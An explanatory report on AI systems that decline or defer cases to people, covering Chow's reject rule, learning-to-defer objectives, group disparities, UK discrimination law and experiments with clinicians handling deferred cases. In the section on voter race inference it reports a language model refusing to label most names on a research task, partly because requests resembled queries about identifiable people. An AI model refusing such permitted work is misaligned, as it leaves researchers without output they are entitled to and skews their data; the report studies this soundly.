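# AI systems that decline or escalate cases: do they reduce harm or shift work and liability onto people?

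## What an abstention policy is and when it lowers total harm

An abstention policy is a rule for when an AI system withholds its own decision on a case. Software that reads medical scans may leave a doubtful image to a doctor, a moderation system may send a borderline post to a human reviewer, and a chatbot may reply that it does not know. The reasoning is that a system makes more mistakes on some cases than on others, so if it can roughly identify the harder cases, it should leave them to someone else. Supporters of abstention expect this to reduce total harm. Critics suspect that it only shifts work and blame from the organisation that runs the system to whoever has to deal with those cases.

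A mail-sorting machine reads handwritten postcodes and drops each envelope into a bin. When it cannot read a digit, it abstains. Deferral means passing the case to a named person or role who must decide it, such as a clerk whose job is to read the envelope. Escalation means sending a case to someone with more authority or expertise, sometimes while the system waits, as when the machine stops the belt over a suspicious parcel until a supervisor replies. The postal service might also just return the letter to its sender, which is abstention without deferral. In this report, a receiver is anyone who has to deal with a declined case, so the clerk, the supervisor and the sender are all receivers, even though the sender never agreed to the job.

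Engineers usually describe a policy with two numbers. Coverage is the share of cases the system decides itself, and selective risk is the error rate on those cases. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) sets s(x) to 1 when the system keeps case x and 0 when it declines, so coverage is the probability that s(X) = 1, and selective risk is the average loss given that s(X) = 1. A designer can achieve low selective risk by accepting low coverage. For example, a mail-sorting machine that reads only typed envelopes will rarely be wrong. Neither number measures outcomes for the declined cases, which are usually harder than average because the system declined them for being hard.

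*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes three ways to set an abstention policy. A designer can assign penalties to errors and declined cases, fix the coverage (the share of cases the system decides) and minimize the risk, or fix the risk and maximize the coverage. For the clerk who handles declined cases, fixed coverage makes the workload predictable, while fixed risk makes it grow whenever the handwriting gets worse. The paper also distinguishes ambiguous cases, such as a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7, from unfamiliar ones, such as a numeral system the machine has never met and may misread with full confidence. Unfamiliar cases accumulate under distribution shift, when the cases a system meets in use differ from those it was built and tested on.

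### Chow's rule

The basic rule for when a system should decline a case comes from C. K. Chow, an IBM researcher who worked on character recognition. He published a first version in 1957 and a fuller analysis, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, in 1970.

Suppose a correct answer has a loss of 0, an error has a loss of 1, and declining has a loss of d, somewhere between 0 and 1. For each case, let p be the highest probability the system assigns to any possible answer. If the system gives that answer, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is 1 − p. Declining has a lower expected loss when 1 − p > d, that is, when p < 1 − d. The total expected loss is the sum over cases, so choosing the option with the lower expected loss in each case also minimises the total. With d = 0.2, the value that *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*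 (2020) uses for illustration, the system answers only when p is above 0.8, so it answers whether p is 0.88 or 0.96.

Every kept case has an error probability of at most d, so selective risk cannot exceed d. The last case the system declines had a probability d of being wrong, so declining it prevents only d errors on average. At d = 0.2, the system would have been right on about four in five of the last few cases it declined. Chow noted that rejecting cases also discards some answers that would have been correct, and that more of these are lost per error avoided as the system rejects more cases. With only two possible answers, even a coin-flip case has a one-half chance of being right, so declining a single case can't be expected to prevent more than half an error.

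Most of the current debate is about d, the penalty for rejecting a case. The rule uses the same d for every case, even when the clerk is tired or the tray is full, and doesn't specify who bears it. Chow's rejected cases go to "exceptional handling, such as rescan or manual inspection", and the analysis doesn't cover what happens next. That was probably a fair simplification for a page reader, since a person can usually read a smudged numeral correctly in a second or two, but a person looking at a medical scan that defeated the software may well not get it right.

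Chow's rule also needs p to be accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejects when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes instead.

A language model's behavior can differ greatly from the abstention rule stated in its prompt. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues propose that tests put a version of Chow's rule into the prompt: answer only if you are more than t confident, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a loss of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. An answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p > t, so t corresponds to 1 − d in Chow's rule. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*,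 tested an equivalent rule on 12 checkpoints (saved stages of training) of four small open models. At t = 0.75, adding one line telling the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased the abstention rate but instead lowered it by 0.8 percentage points.

These models had at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones do somewhat better. Four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as t rose, though Moon notes that at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four would have scored higher by abstaining every time. Moon also tried applying the threshold to a recalibrated confidence score instead of letting the model decide. Coverage then fell as t rose, as it should, but when Moon calibrated the score on one set of trivia questions and used it on another,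 this method did worse at 0.75 than the plain "I abstain" line. So a high abstention rate is poor evidence that a system is weighing the chance of error against the drawbacks of declining.

### Counting the human's mistakes

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced the term "learning to defer" for policies that take the receiver's mistakes into account. When a model defers a case, someone else often has to decide it, and that person can err too. In their hypothetical example, a model is bad at spotting non-pigmented melanoma, but the doctor who receives those cases is even worse, so the model should answer despite its uncertainty. Where the doctor knows a disease well, the model should defer more readily than its own uncertainty would suggest. If the doctor's decisions are biased against some group, a less biased model should probably defer less often on that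 group's cases. Madras and colleagues also proved that rejection with a constant penalty is the special case of their setting in which the human's expected loss is the same on every case.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, put the objective in a form that later papers build on. Let h(x) be the model's answer on case x, m the human's answer and y the truth, and let r(x) = 1 mean that the model defers. The loss to minimise is

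L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over cases. The first term counts the model's errors on the cases it keeps, the second the human's errors on the cases it hands over. The best policy is to defer whenever the human is at least as likely to be right on that case as the model's top answer. Mozannar and Sontag also allow an extra charge c(x) for asking the human at all. The model then defers when its own chance of error is at least the human's chance of error plus c(x).

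Chow's d is thus split into a human error rate and a penalty for using the human's attention, both of which can vary from case to case. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) also separate the two in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, but keep the penalty constant. They point out that removing the human's loss gives Chow's setting, which doesn't model how well the deferred cases are handled. The rule barely changes when there are several possible receivers. In the version studied by Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, the case goes to the expert most likely to be right on it, provided that expert is more likely to be right than the model.

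The objective clearly improves on a fixed d, but a designer can still give it poor inputs. It accounts for waiting time and wages only if someone includes them in c(x), and the human error rate has to come from records of past decisions, which people may have made under quite different conditions.

### The harm sum

Total harm under an abstention policy has three parts: the AI system's errors on the cases it keeps, human errors on the cases it declines, and the harm from delay plus the cost of labour. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, minimise the sum of the first two parts, with doctors handling the declined cases. In their model, the doctors' errors depend on how much effort each case gets, and total effort is capped. The cap limits labour but doesn't count its cost or the harm from delay, so both still have to be added separately.

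Delay is hard to account for because it depends on the policy itself. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, observe that the classical model of deferral assigns a fixed penalty and assumes an immediate answer, whereas a real review queue gets longer with every case the system adds. A harmful post that the AI has left up continues to do harm while it waits for review. They cite Facebook's figures for spring 2023, about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers. That is 4 million posts per reviewer, so a policy that declined one post in a thousand would still give each reviewer 4,000 a month. Their proposed policy sends a post to review only if the expected loss from leaving it to the AI outweighs the delay it would cause to other posts. Unlike Chow's threshold, theirs therefore changes with the length of the queue.

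Suppose an AI system decides 10,000 cases and gets 500 wrong, an error rate of 5%. If it instead declines 1,000 of those cases, including 300 that it would have got wrong, its coverage is 90%. It then makes 200 errors in the 9,000 cases it still decides, so its error rate on those cases, called selective risk, is 2.2%.

Declining 1,000 cases does not by itself improve outcomes, because the system gives the same answers as before to the 9,000 cases it keeps, including the same 200 wrong ones. Any gain has to come from the people who decide the declined cases. At five minutes a case, they spend about 83 hours on the work, however well they do it.

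| Human error rate on declined cases | Human errors | Total errors | Change from 500 | Review time per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 300 | −200 | 25 minutes |
| 20% | 200 | 400 | −100 | 50 minutes |
| 30% | 300 | 500 | 0 | none avoided |
| 40% | 400 | 600 | +100 | none avoided |

The break-even point is 30% because that is the AI's own error rate on the cases it declines. Its overall error rate of 5% is irrelevant. Reviewers who get 20% of the declined cases wrong have four times that overall rate, yet they still bring the total down to 400. A hospital whose doctors are right on 95% of routine cases also cannot assume that their error rate on declined cases will stay under 30%, because the AI now handles the routine ones itself.

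Counting the reviewers' labour lowers the error rate at which the policy breaks even. At a 20% error rate, the reviewers avoid 100 errors in 83 hours, or one error per 50 minutes of work. Most people would accept that to avoid missed cancers, but it is a poor use of time if the errors are misfiled holiday photographs. If each five-minute review counts as a twentieth of an error, the reviews add 50 to total harm, bringing it to 450, and the reviewers' error rate has to stay below 25% for the policy to help. Any delay that harms the people waiting lowers that limit further. The calculation also assumes that the 300 errors are among the declined cases, which is the assumption most exposed to distribution shift.

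### Three claims in one argument

People who argue about abstention tend to conflate three claims: that it lowers total harm, that it spreads the burden unevenly (some people's cases wait longer, some people do the reviewing), and that it leaves people legally responsible for the failures of a system they had no real control over. Critics call such a person a liability sink. Each claim needs its own evidence: error counts and hours for total harm, a breakdown by person and group for the burden, and contracts, statutes and court decisions for liability.

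All three can be true at once, as the invented example shows with a few more assumptions. Suppose reviewers err 20% of the time, so total errors fall from 500 to 400. Suppose also that 2,000 of the 10,000 cases concern people from one district, and that 600 of the 1,000 declined cases are theirs. People from that district then have a 30% chance of waiting for a human decision, against 5% for everyone else, though they may also get most of the benefit, since only declined cases improve. Finally, suppose two reviewers do all 83 hours of work under a contract that makes whoever decides a declined case answerable for it. The company answered for all 500 errors before and now answers for 200. Its exposure falls by 300 errors while the total falls by only 100, because the reviewers now answer for the other 200, even though they didn't choose the threshold, the number of cases or the five minutes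 allowed for each.

A company that advertises the 100 avoided errors and a union that complains about the 200 newly attributed ones are both right about the same accounts. A fairer contract could address the union's complaint, but it would leave the error count at 400. A better threshold could reduce the errors without any change to the contract.

Without abstention, the system answers every case, and nobody reviews the 300 errors it could have flagged. The most direct evidence that abstention reduces errors comes from Raghu and colleagues, who studied the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, from photographs of the retina. Doctors alone had an error rate of roughly 5.5% and the algorithm alone 4%, while splitting the cases between them lowered it to about 3.5%. Abstention therefore helped even though the algorithm was more accurate than the doctors on average.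 The algorithm made no errors on around 40% of the images, and the time doctors saved on these could go to second and third opinions on the harder ones. Automating those images should be acceptable even to people who consider a machine's error much worse than a human's, because the machine made no errors on them. However, the study calculated the effect of this split from grades that doctors had already given, when no machine was choosing their cases.

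Critics can point out that the policy itself changes the human error rate in the harm sum, so a designer can't treat that rate as a constant. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) had 226 people classify galaxy images that a deferral algorithm had declined. Those who got a heavily lopsided mix of the two types were less accurate on the more common type than those who got a balanced mix. The number of cases also matters. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, where 50 is typical, and models human accuracy as rising with practice and then falling with fatigue. The operator sets the threshold and saves labour on the cases the system keeps, but it may bear little of the harm from waiting, or of the blame when a tired reviewer gets a case wrong. In the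 worked example, a rise in the reviewers' error rate from 20% to 30% would cancel the whole gain, and an operator that tracked only coverage and selective risk would not notice.

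## Whose cases are declined: selective classifiers tested across groups

A selective classifier abstains when its confidence is below a threshold. Its coverage and selective risk are averages over everyone it serves, so both can look good while one group does badly. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found that this happens with ordinary confidence thresholds.

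The study uses five public datasets in which a model can get most answers right by a shortcut. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the model must say whether someone is blond, and it can use gender as a clue because most of the blond people are women. In CheXpert-device, the model must find fluid around the lung in a chest X-ray. Doctors often drain the fluid with a tube, so the model can look for the tube instead. The shortcuts in the other three datasets are backgrounds for identifying birds (Waterbirds), mentions of Christianity for detecting toxic comments (CivilComments), and negation words for judging how two sentences relate logically (MultiNLI).

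Each group was defined by the correct answer and whether the shortcut was present. Blond men, for example, were one group, with only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs. The researchers trained standard models without the group labels, then raised the confidence threshold from zero and recorded each group's accuracy on the cases the model still answered.

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the worst group (the one with the lowest accuracy before any abstention) did much worse than the average. On CelebA, its accuracy fell as the threshold rose. On Waterbirds, CheXpert-device and CivilComments, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On MultiNLI, it rose from 65% to 75% as coverage fell from 100% to 50%, but the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. A second way of measuring confidence gave similar results.

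Jones and colleagues also compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread its abstentions across the groups at random. The real classifiers did substantially worse on the worst-performing group.

These results show what can happen but are little guide to how often it does, because the researchers picked datasets where earlier work had already found shortcuts. The groups are also narrower than "men" or "women" because they are defined partly by the correct answer. But they can be the people who most need a correct answer. For example, if a patient has fluid around the lung and no tube, doctors may not have found the fluid yet.

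### Why a higher threshold can lower accuracy

The explanation uses a quantity called the margin, which is the model's confidence with a plus sign if the answer is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. A threshold τ removes every case with a margin between −τ and τ. If F(m) is the share of a group's cases with a margin of at most m, the group's accuracy on the remaining cases is

A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ))

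The numerator counts confident right answers, and F(−τ) counts confident wrong ones. Raising τ reduces both, so accuracy improves only if the confident wrong answers fall by a larger percentage.

If a group's margins follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the odds that an answer with confidence m is right equal the curve's height at m divided by its height at −m, or e^(2μm/σ²). These odds grow with confidence if μ is positive and shrink if it is negative. With μ = −0.5 and σ = 1, an answer with confidence 1 is right 27% of the time and an answer with confidence 2 only 12% of the time. Jones and colleagues proved more generally that, for a broad family of symmetric curves, accuracy rises with the threshold if the group starts at 50% or above and falls if it starts below. On a yes-or-no question, a model drops below 50% only when something systematically misleads it, as gender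 does with blond men. If the margin curve is lopsided, accuracy can also rise and then fall in a group that starts above 50%.

An invented example with two groups shows the effect on the average. The system declines all its low-confidence cases.

| | Group A (900 people) | Group B (100 people) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence: right / wrong | 150 / 90 | 25 / 25 | 175 / 115 |
| High confidence: right / wrong | 630 / 30 | 15 / 35 | 645 / 65 |
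| Accuracy with no abstention | 86.7% | 40% | 82% |
| Accuracy on kept cases | 95.5% | 30% | 90.8% |
| Coverage | 73.3% | 50% | 71% |

Group B's accuracy falls by 10 points while the average rises by almost 9, but the system hasn't given anyone in group B a worse answer. If reviewers err on 20% of the declined cases in both groups, total errors fall from 120 to 78 in group A, a 35% reduction, and from 60 to 45 in group B, a 25% reduction.

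So a fall in a group's selective accuracy doesn't prove that abstention has harmed the group, but it does suggest that the threshold is sending reviewers the wrong cases. If reviewers had taken group B's 50 high-confidence cases instead, and made errors at the same 20% rate, the group would have had 35 errors in total.

A model that is equally accurate for every group before abstaining largely escapes the problem. Jones and colleagues derived a condition that a classifier must meet to do at least as well as random abstention for the worst group at every threshold:

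f_others(0) / f_worst(0) ≤ (1 − A_others) / (1 − A_worst)

Here A is a group's accuracy with no abstention, and f(0) is the density of the group's margins at zero, which determines how quickly the classifier starts to decline that group's cases. If the error rate is 20% for the worst group and 5% for the others, the right-hand side is one quarter. To meet the condition, the classifier must start declining the worst group's cases at least four times as fast as everyone else's. When the error rates are equal, the right-hand side is 1, and the classifier need only start declining the worst group's cases as fast as everyone else's.

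The researchers tested this with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains a model to minimise the loss of its worst-performing group. Accuracy then rose in the worst groups too as coverage fell, at close to the rate of random abstention. In theory, equal starting accuracy is not quite enough, because the whole margin curve matters, but group DRO also made the groups' curves more similar.

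The paper left open whether coverage can fairly differ between groups and how to account for the downsides of abstaining. The condition above makes those questions hard to avoid, because while a model remains less accurate for one group, keeping that group from falling further behind tends to require declining its cases more often.

### Declined more often, or kept and misjudged

Someone whose case the system declines may wait longer, face extra questions and depend on which official picks up the file. If the system is confident enough to decide the case itself, the person gets a quick answer, but no reviewer checks it for mistakes. A loan applicant could reasonably prefer either, depending on how urgent the loan is and how good the reviewers are. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) also warns of abuse through "strategic abstention", in which an institution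 uses uncertainty as an excuse to defer people it would rather not serve.

A model can decline one group's cases more often and also make more errors on the cases it accepts from that group. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) asked language models to infer the race of North Carolina voters from their names and compared the answers with the voters' self-reported race. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from 2025, gave no usable label for 75.0% of Black voters, 67.5% of White voters, 29.4% of Asian voters and 18.2% of Hispanic voters. When it gave a label, it was right for 67.2% of Black voters, compared with 88.9% of Asian voters and 94.4% of Hispanic voters. Overall, it labelled 16.8% of Black voters correctly.

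Researchers who use such labels often drop the missing names, so no reviewer corrects the omissions. The sample was 25% Black, but only 9.7% Black according to Haiku's labels. The missing cases also differed within groups. Black voters marked "Unknown" had a mean age of 55.0, compared with 50.1 for all Black voters, and correcting the totals by race can't remove that difference.

Confidence explains only part of this pattern. Adding a voter's county makes a name more informative, yet it cut Haiku's coverage from about half to 31.1%. Pipal and colleagues note that models refuse more often when a request resembles a query about an identifiable person. On the same task, Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 90.7% of the voters and was right on 78.6% of those. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) also links abstention to the later stages of training that shape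 a model's behaviour. The models in that study abstained disproportionately on the non-binary category, and some hardly abstained at all.

Decline rates do not always differ between groups, and where they do, the cause may not be bias. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict whether a pupil will answer a mathematics question correctly. With the overall abstention rate set at 20%, the rates for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender were all between 19% and 22%. Abstention rose with age, from 15–18% in the younger year groups to 22–29% in the older ones, most likely because older pupils get harder questions. An auditor who looked only at decline rates could mistake that rise for bias. They could also miss a group whose cases the system accepts at the normal rate but gets wrong.

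### When abstention may be unlawful discrimination

The most detailed legal analysis so far, *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026; first posted in August 2025), concerns the United Kingdom. It considers systems that advise a lender on credit or a judge on the risk of reoffending, where a person makes every decision. Under "selective abstention", this person doesn't see the model's prediction when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The paper compares this with "selective friction", which always shows the prediction but adds a yellow flag when it is uncertain.

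The Equality Act 2010 prohibits direct discrimination, which is treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. With narrow exceptions, a defendant cannot justify it. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that an uncertainty threshold counts as direct discrimination, because uncertainty also reflects data quality, sample size and model fit, which makes it a poor stand-in for race or sex.

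Sargeant and colleagues think indirect discrimination is the more likely claim. A claimant would point to a rule that applies to everyone, here the threshold, and show that it puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. If a lender's records are thinner for some ethnic groups, applications from those groups will go to unaided review more often, take longer and depend more on the individual loan officer. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this difference in procedure is enough, even without evidence that the final decisions were worse.

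The lender could defend the threshold as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, such as fewer wrongful refusals. It would need evidence that unaided reviewers make fewer mistakes on the uncertain cases, so the legal defence partly depends on the human error rate in the harm sum. It would also have to explain why it didn't choose a less discriminatory option. Sargeant and colleagues suggest recalibrating the model, setting thresholds by group, or using friction. But a lender that openly set thresholds by race could face a claim of direct discrimination.

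Public bodies have a further duty to investigate. In a case about facial recognition by South Wales Police, the Court of Appeal found a breach without requiring proof that the software was biased, because the force had not taken reasonable steps to check it for racial or sex bias.

Sargeant and colleagues consider friction legally preferable because everyone goes through the same process and the decision-maker still gets the prediction. They are much less sure that it produces better decisions. A lender might see a prediction that an applicant will repay, treat the fact that it is flagged as uncertain as a reason for suspicion, and refuse. The evidence they cite suggests that most human overrides are no better than random or favour people who are already advantaged. Friction could also become a formality. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision with "meaningful human involvement"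 falls outside the safeguards for solely automated ones, which gives firms a reason to add a reviewer who agrees with every prediction.

The argument is strongest where a deployer's own records show unequal decline rates. Its general premise is that uncertainty concentrates in under-represented groups. That is plausible for credit but didn't fully hold for the North Carolina voters, because Haiku declined White names far more often than Hispanic ones.

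### Technical repairs and their costs

Group DRO needs group labels for the training data, which many organisations don't have or may not collect, and it may also fail. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to detect toxic comments. With ordinary training, the model's overall error rate fell from 5.35% to 0.75% when it declined the 30% of comments it was least confident about. But for comments that mentioned white people, the error rate stayed at 14% or more at every level of coverage, because the model was confident in its mistakes.

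With group DRO, the overall error rate rose as the system declined more cases, because after training the model's confidence no longer tracked whether it was correct. This contradicts Jones and colleagues' result. The two studies used different models and groupings, and Surana's identity groups had only 83 to 566 test comments each, so the conflict may come from how the studies were set up. A developer who uses group DRO should still check that abstention reduces errors after training.

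Bu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, train the model so that a given confidence score corresponds to the same chance of being right in every group. They prove that if this holds exactly, raising the confidence threshold never lowers any group's accuracy. The method needs group labels and a separate predictor for each group during training, and in practice it only approximates the condition. It also does nothing to equalise coverage. If one group's records are noisier, accurate scores for that group will be lower, and the system will decline more of that group's cases.

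Another approach leaves the model alone and sets a separate threshold for each group. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three open models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters, using groups of questions rather than people. When the mix of groups changed moderately, a single threshold exceeded the permitted error rate in up to 47% of trials. Separate thresholds cut this to zero for two of the models on a science test, but lowered the share of questions those models answered by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder test, the method either made the models abstain on everything or left some excess error. Small groups are a problem because a handful of correct answers can't rule out a high error rate. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) tries to avoid penalising them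 by drawing on evidence from the larger groups they belong to. Its method abstains only when the evidence rules out every consistent prediction.

A designer can also make fairness a constraint on the abstention rule. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) fixes the abstention rate for each group and minimises errors within those limits. Yin, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Classifiers that Abstain without Harm*, also limit the gap between groups and require that no group's accuracy fall below its original level. Suppose two groups differ by 30 points in the share of qualified applicants, the model errs on 10% of each, and the permitted gap in acceptance rates is 5 points. Their formula then requires the system to decline at least 5.6% of the better-qualified group.

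Abstention alone often can't close the gap, so the method also reverses some of the model's decisions. In one example from Yin and colleagues, the model accepts 30% of one group and 70% of the other, and the system may abstain on at most 10% of each. To reduce the gap to 10 points, it abstains on 10% of the second group and changes another 20% from acceptance to refusal. Those refused applicants could reasonably say they were harmed, despite the name "abstain without harm". However, this simplified example leaves out the full method's limit on each group's error rate. Yin and colleagues also show that requiring equal abstention rates across groups raises the overall error rate. The no-harm guarantee holds strictly only on the training data, and some accuracies fell slightly on new cases.

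*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* describes a system that gives reviewers a reason with each case it passes to them. The system checks for patterns of unfavourable predictions for particular groups, then compares the person with similar people inside and outside a favoured reference group. If the prediction appears unfair but has high confidence, the system passes it to a reviewer with that comparison attached. If it appears unfair and has low confidence, the system reverses it automatically, which saves labour but removes the human check from a contested decision.

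Abstention alone is a poor substitute for these repairs. In the benchmark *FairlyUncertain* (2024), it lowered the error rate without making predictions more balanced between groups, and methods that never abstained scored best on five of six fairness measures. However, researchers have mostly judged the repairs on the cases the system keeps. Yin and colleagues leave the inclusion of human decisions on declined cases to future work, so their results don't show whether the people a hospital or bank sends to reviewers end up better off.

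## How people decide the cases handed to them: the experiment with 259 clinicians

The human error rate in the harm calculation usually comes from decisions people made without AI. This assumes that a doctor will handle a declined case like any other. Researchers tested this assumption in an online experiment with 259 hospital clinicians in the United States, first reported in August 2025. The assumption held for overall accuracy but not for the kinds of mistakes the clinicians made.

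The cases came from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't keep up with the body's need for oxygen. Clinicians read a summary of each patient's history, laboratory results and chest X-ray. They judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) or some combination, and chose treatments. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's full record to settle the correct diagnosis.

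Each clinician decided three cases unaided and then six with an AI tool that scored each disease from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. For the other 134, the tool withheld some scores and displayed a notice that it was deferring to the clinician. Before continuing, these 134 clinicians had to correctly answer a question about what deferral meant. The correct answer was that the tool might or might not have predicted the disease, and that they should make their own assessment.

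The researchers used the correct answers to choose which scores to withhold. Of the 135 predictions (three for each patient), they chose 28 on which the model's accuracy averaged 10%. Everyone saw the other 107, which were 91% accurate. A clinician in the second group might see scores for pneumonia and heart failure next to a blank for COPD.

For the diseases with bad predictions, clinicians were right 66% of the time without AI, 56% when they saw the predictions and 64% when the tool withheld them. The fall to 56% is an example of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when one's own judgement would have been better. Withholding the predictions restored most of the lost accuracy, but missed diagnoses were then 18% more common, and missed treatments 35% more common, than with no AI.

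Those two percentages are relative increases. A later version of the paper gives the underlying rates and separates diagnosis from treatment, with slightly different accuracy figures:

| | No AI | Bad predictions shown | Bad predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Diagnosis: disease present but missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Diagnosis: disease absent but diagnosed | 28% | 44% | 21% |
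| Treatment: accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment: needed but not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Treatment: given but not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |

In diagnosis, deferral made clinicians more likely to answer "no". They missed more disease but raised fewer false alarms, so their accuracy hardly changed. In treatment, they withheld needed care more often and gave unneeded care no less often.

How bad this is depends on how much worse a missed treatment is than an unnecessary one. At the rates in the table, over 100 decisions where treatment is needed and 100 where it isn't, clinicians make 71 errors without AI, 96 with the bad predictions and 83 with deferral. Withholding the bad predictions therefore prevents 13 of the 25 errors they add. If a missed treatment counts as three errors, the totals become 133, 178 and 167, and withholding prevents only 11 of the 45 added.

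The researchers suggest that some clinicians took a missing score to mean that the disease was absent, even though they had passed the comprehension question. The scores they could see may also have brought those diseases to mind more easily (availability bias). Experience with AI may reduce these errors. Among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool at work, the rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher than without AI. Among those who had used one, it was 2 points higher. But the experienced group were also older and more likely to be physicians, and the study was too small to test this difference properly.

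The evidence for the main result is also modest. The rise in missed treatments is statistically significant, but the rise in missed diagnoses and the difference in treatment accuracy (62% versus 55%) are not. The 95% intervals for missed treatments are wide, at 22% to 42% without AI and 31% to 53% with deferral. The clinicians were completing 20-minute surveys for a gift card, whereas with a real patient they could order another test or ask a colleague.

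Clinicians always decided the unaided cases first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison with later cases. Clinicians who saw the bad predictions also missed treatments about as often (41%) as those who didn't (42%), so the deferral message may not fully explain the rise. Tiredness seems unlikely to explain it, because the same clinicians missed slightly fewer treatments on the diseases for which they saw accurate scores.

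Choosing the abstentions by hand was a reasonable way to separate clinicians' reactions to abstentions from the quality of the abstention rule, but it also makes the setting unusually favourable to deferral. A system in real use has no access to the correct answers, so it would withhold more good predictions and show more bad ones.

### What simulations leave out

Many studies of deferral take a dataset in which people have already labelled every case, let the algorithm decline some, and use the old labels to estimate how well people would have decided those cases, instead of having people decide them live. Raghu and colleagues made their estimate for retinal photographs this way.

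Let e₀(x) be a person's chance of error on case x with no AI involved, and e₁(x) their chance of error on the same case after a system has declined it. With r(x) = 1 for declined cases, as before, a simulation that uses old labels misstates the total error rate by

E[ (e₁(x) − e₀(x)) · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

If deferral changes how accurately people decide, the overall error rate changes by the share of cases declined multiplied by the average change in the human error rate. In the invented example of 1,000 declined cases, reviewers with a 20% error rate avoided 100 errors. If deferral raised their error rate by 7 points, as the estimates for treatment suggest it might, they would avoid only 30.

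The algorithm may also decline the wrong cases, because the best rule compares the model's chance of error with e₁, and the training data can only be used to estimate e₀. More old labels wouldn't fix this. A developer has to measure e₁ with the actual handoff in place, and again if the threshold or the wording changes.

Abstention can change how people treat the advice they still get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had participants make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. The AI gave some participants advice on every decision, and for others it abstained on a random subset. The quality of the advice was the same in both groups, and participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

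Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice when the adviser sometimes abstained, while those who considered themselves less knowledgeable tended to accept less. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to mental effort. In their view, abstention gives confident people a break from weighing the advice against their own opinion, but leaves unsure people to decide without help. Confident participants who got advice every time also accepted less of it as the session went on, even though it was always sound, and this decline was smaller when the adviser sometimes abstained. Participants were grouped by how they rated their own knowledge, not by their qualifications, so it's unclear whether accountants or doctors would react the same way.

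### What the handoff message should contain

The wording of a handoff is easy to change and can affect accuracy by several points. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using photographs from camera traps in the Serengeti. Wind or heat often sets these cameras off, so about seven in ten pictures contain no animal. An AI system can discard most of the empty ones and pass the doubtful ones to people. The researchers estimated that if the system declined 1% of images, people would have to check about 1,000 pictures a month instead of 109,000.

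Each of 198 people recruited online saw 80 pictures that the system had declined: 20 with no message, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction, and 20 with both. Accuracy was 58.4% with no message and 61.9% with the deferral note alone. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%, averaged over pictures with and without the deferral note.

People followed the AI's prediction more when they were unsure, and wrong predictions hurt accuracy more than correct ones helped. Compared with no message, the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points on pictures the AI had classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on pictures the AI had got wrong. Participants already agreed with the AI on most of the pictures it had got right, so correct predictions could improve fewer answers.

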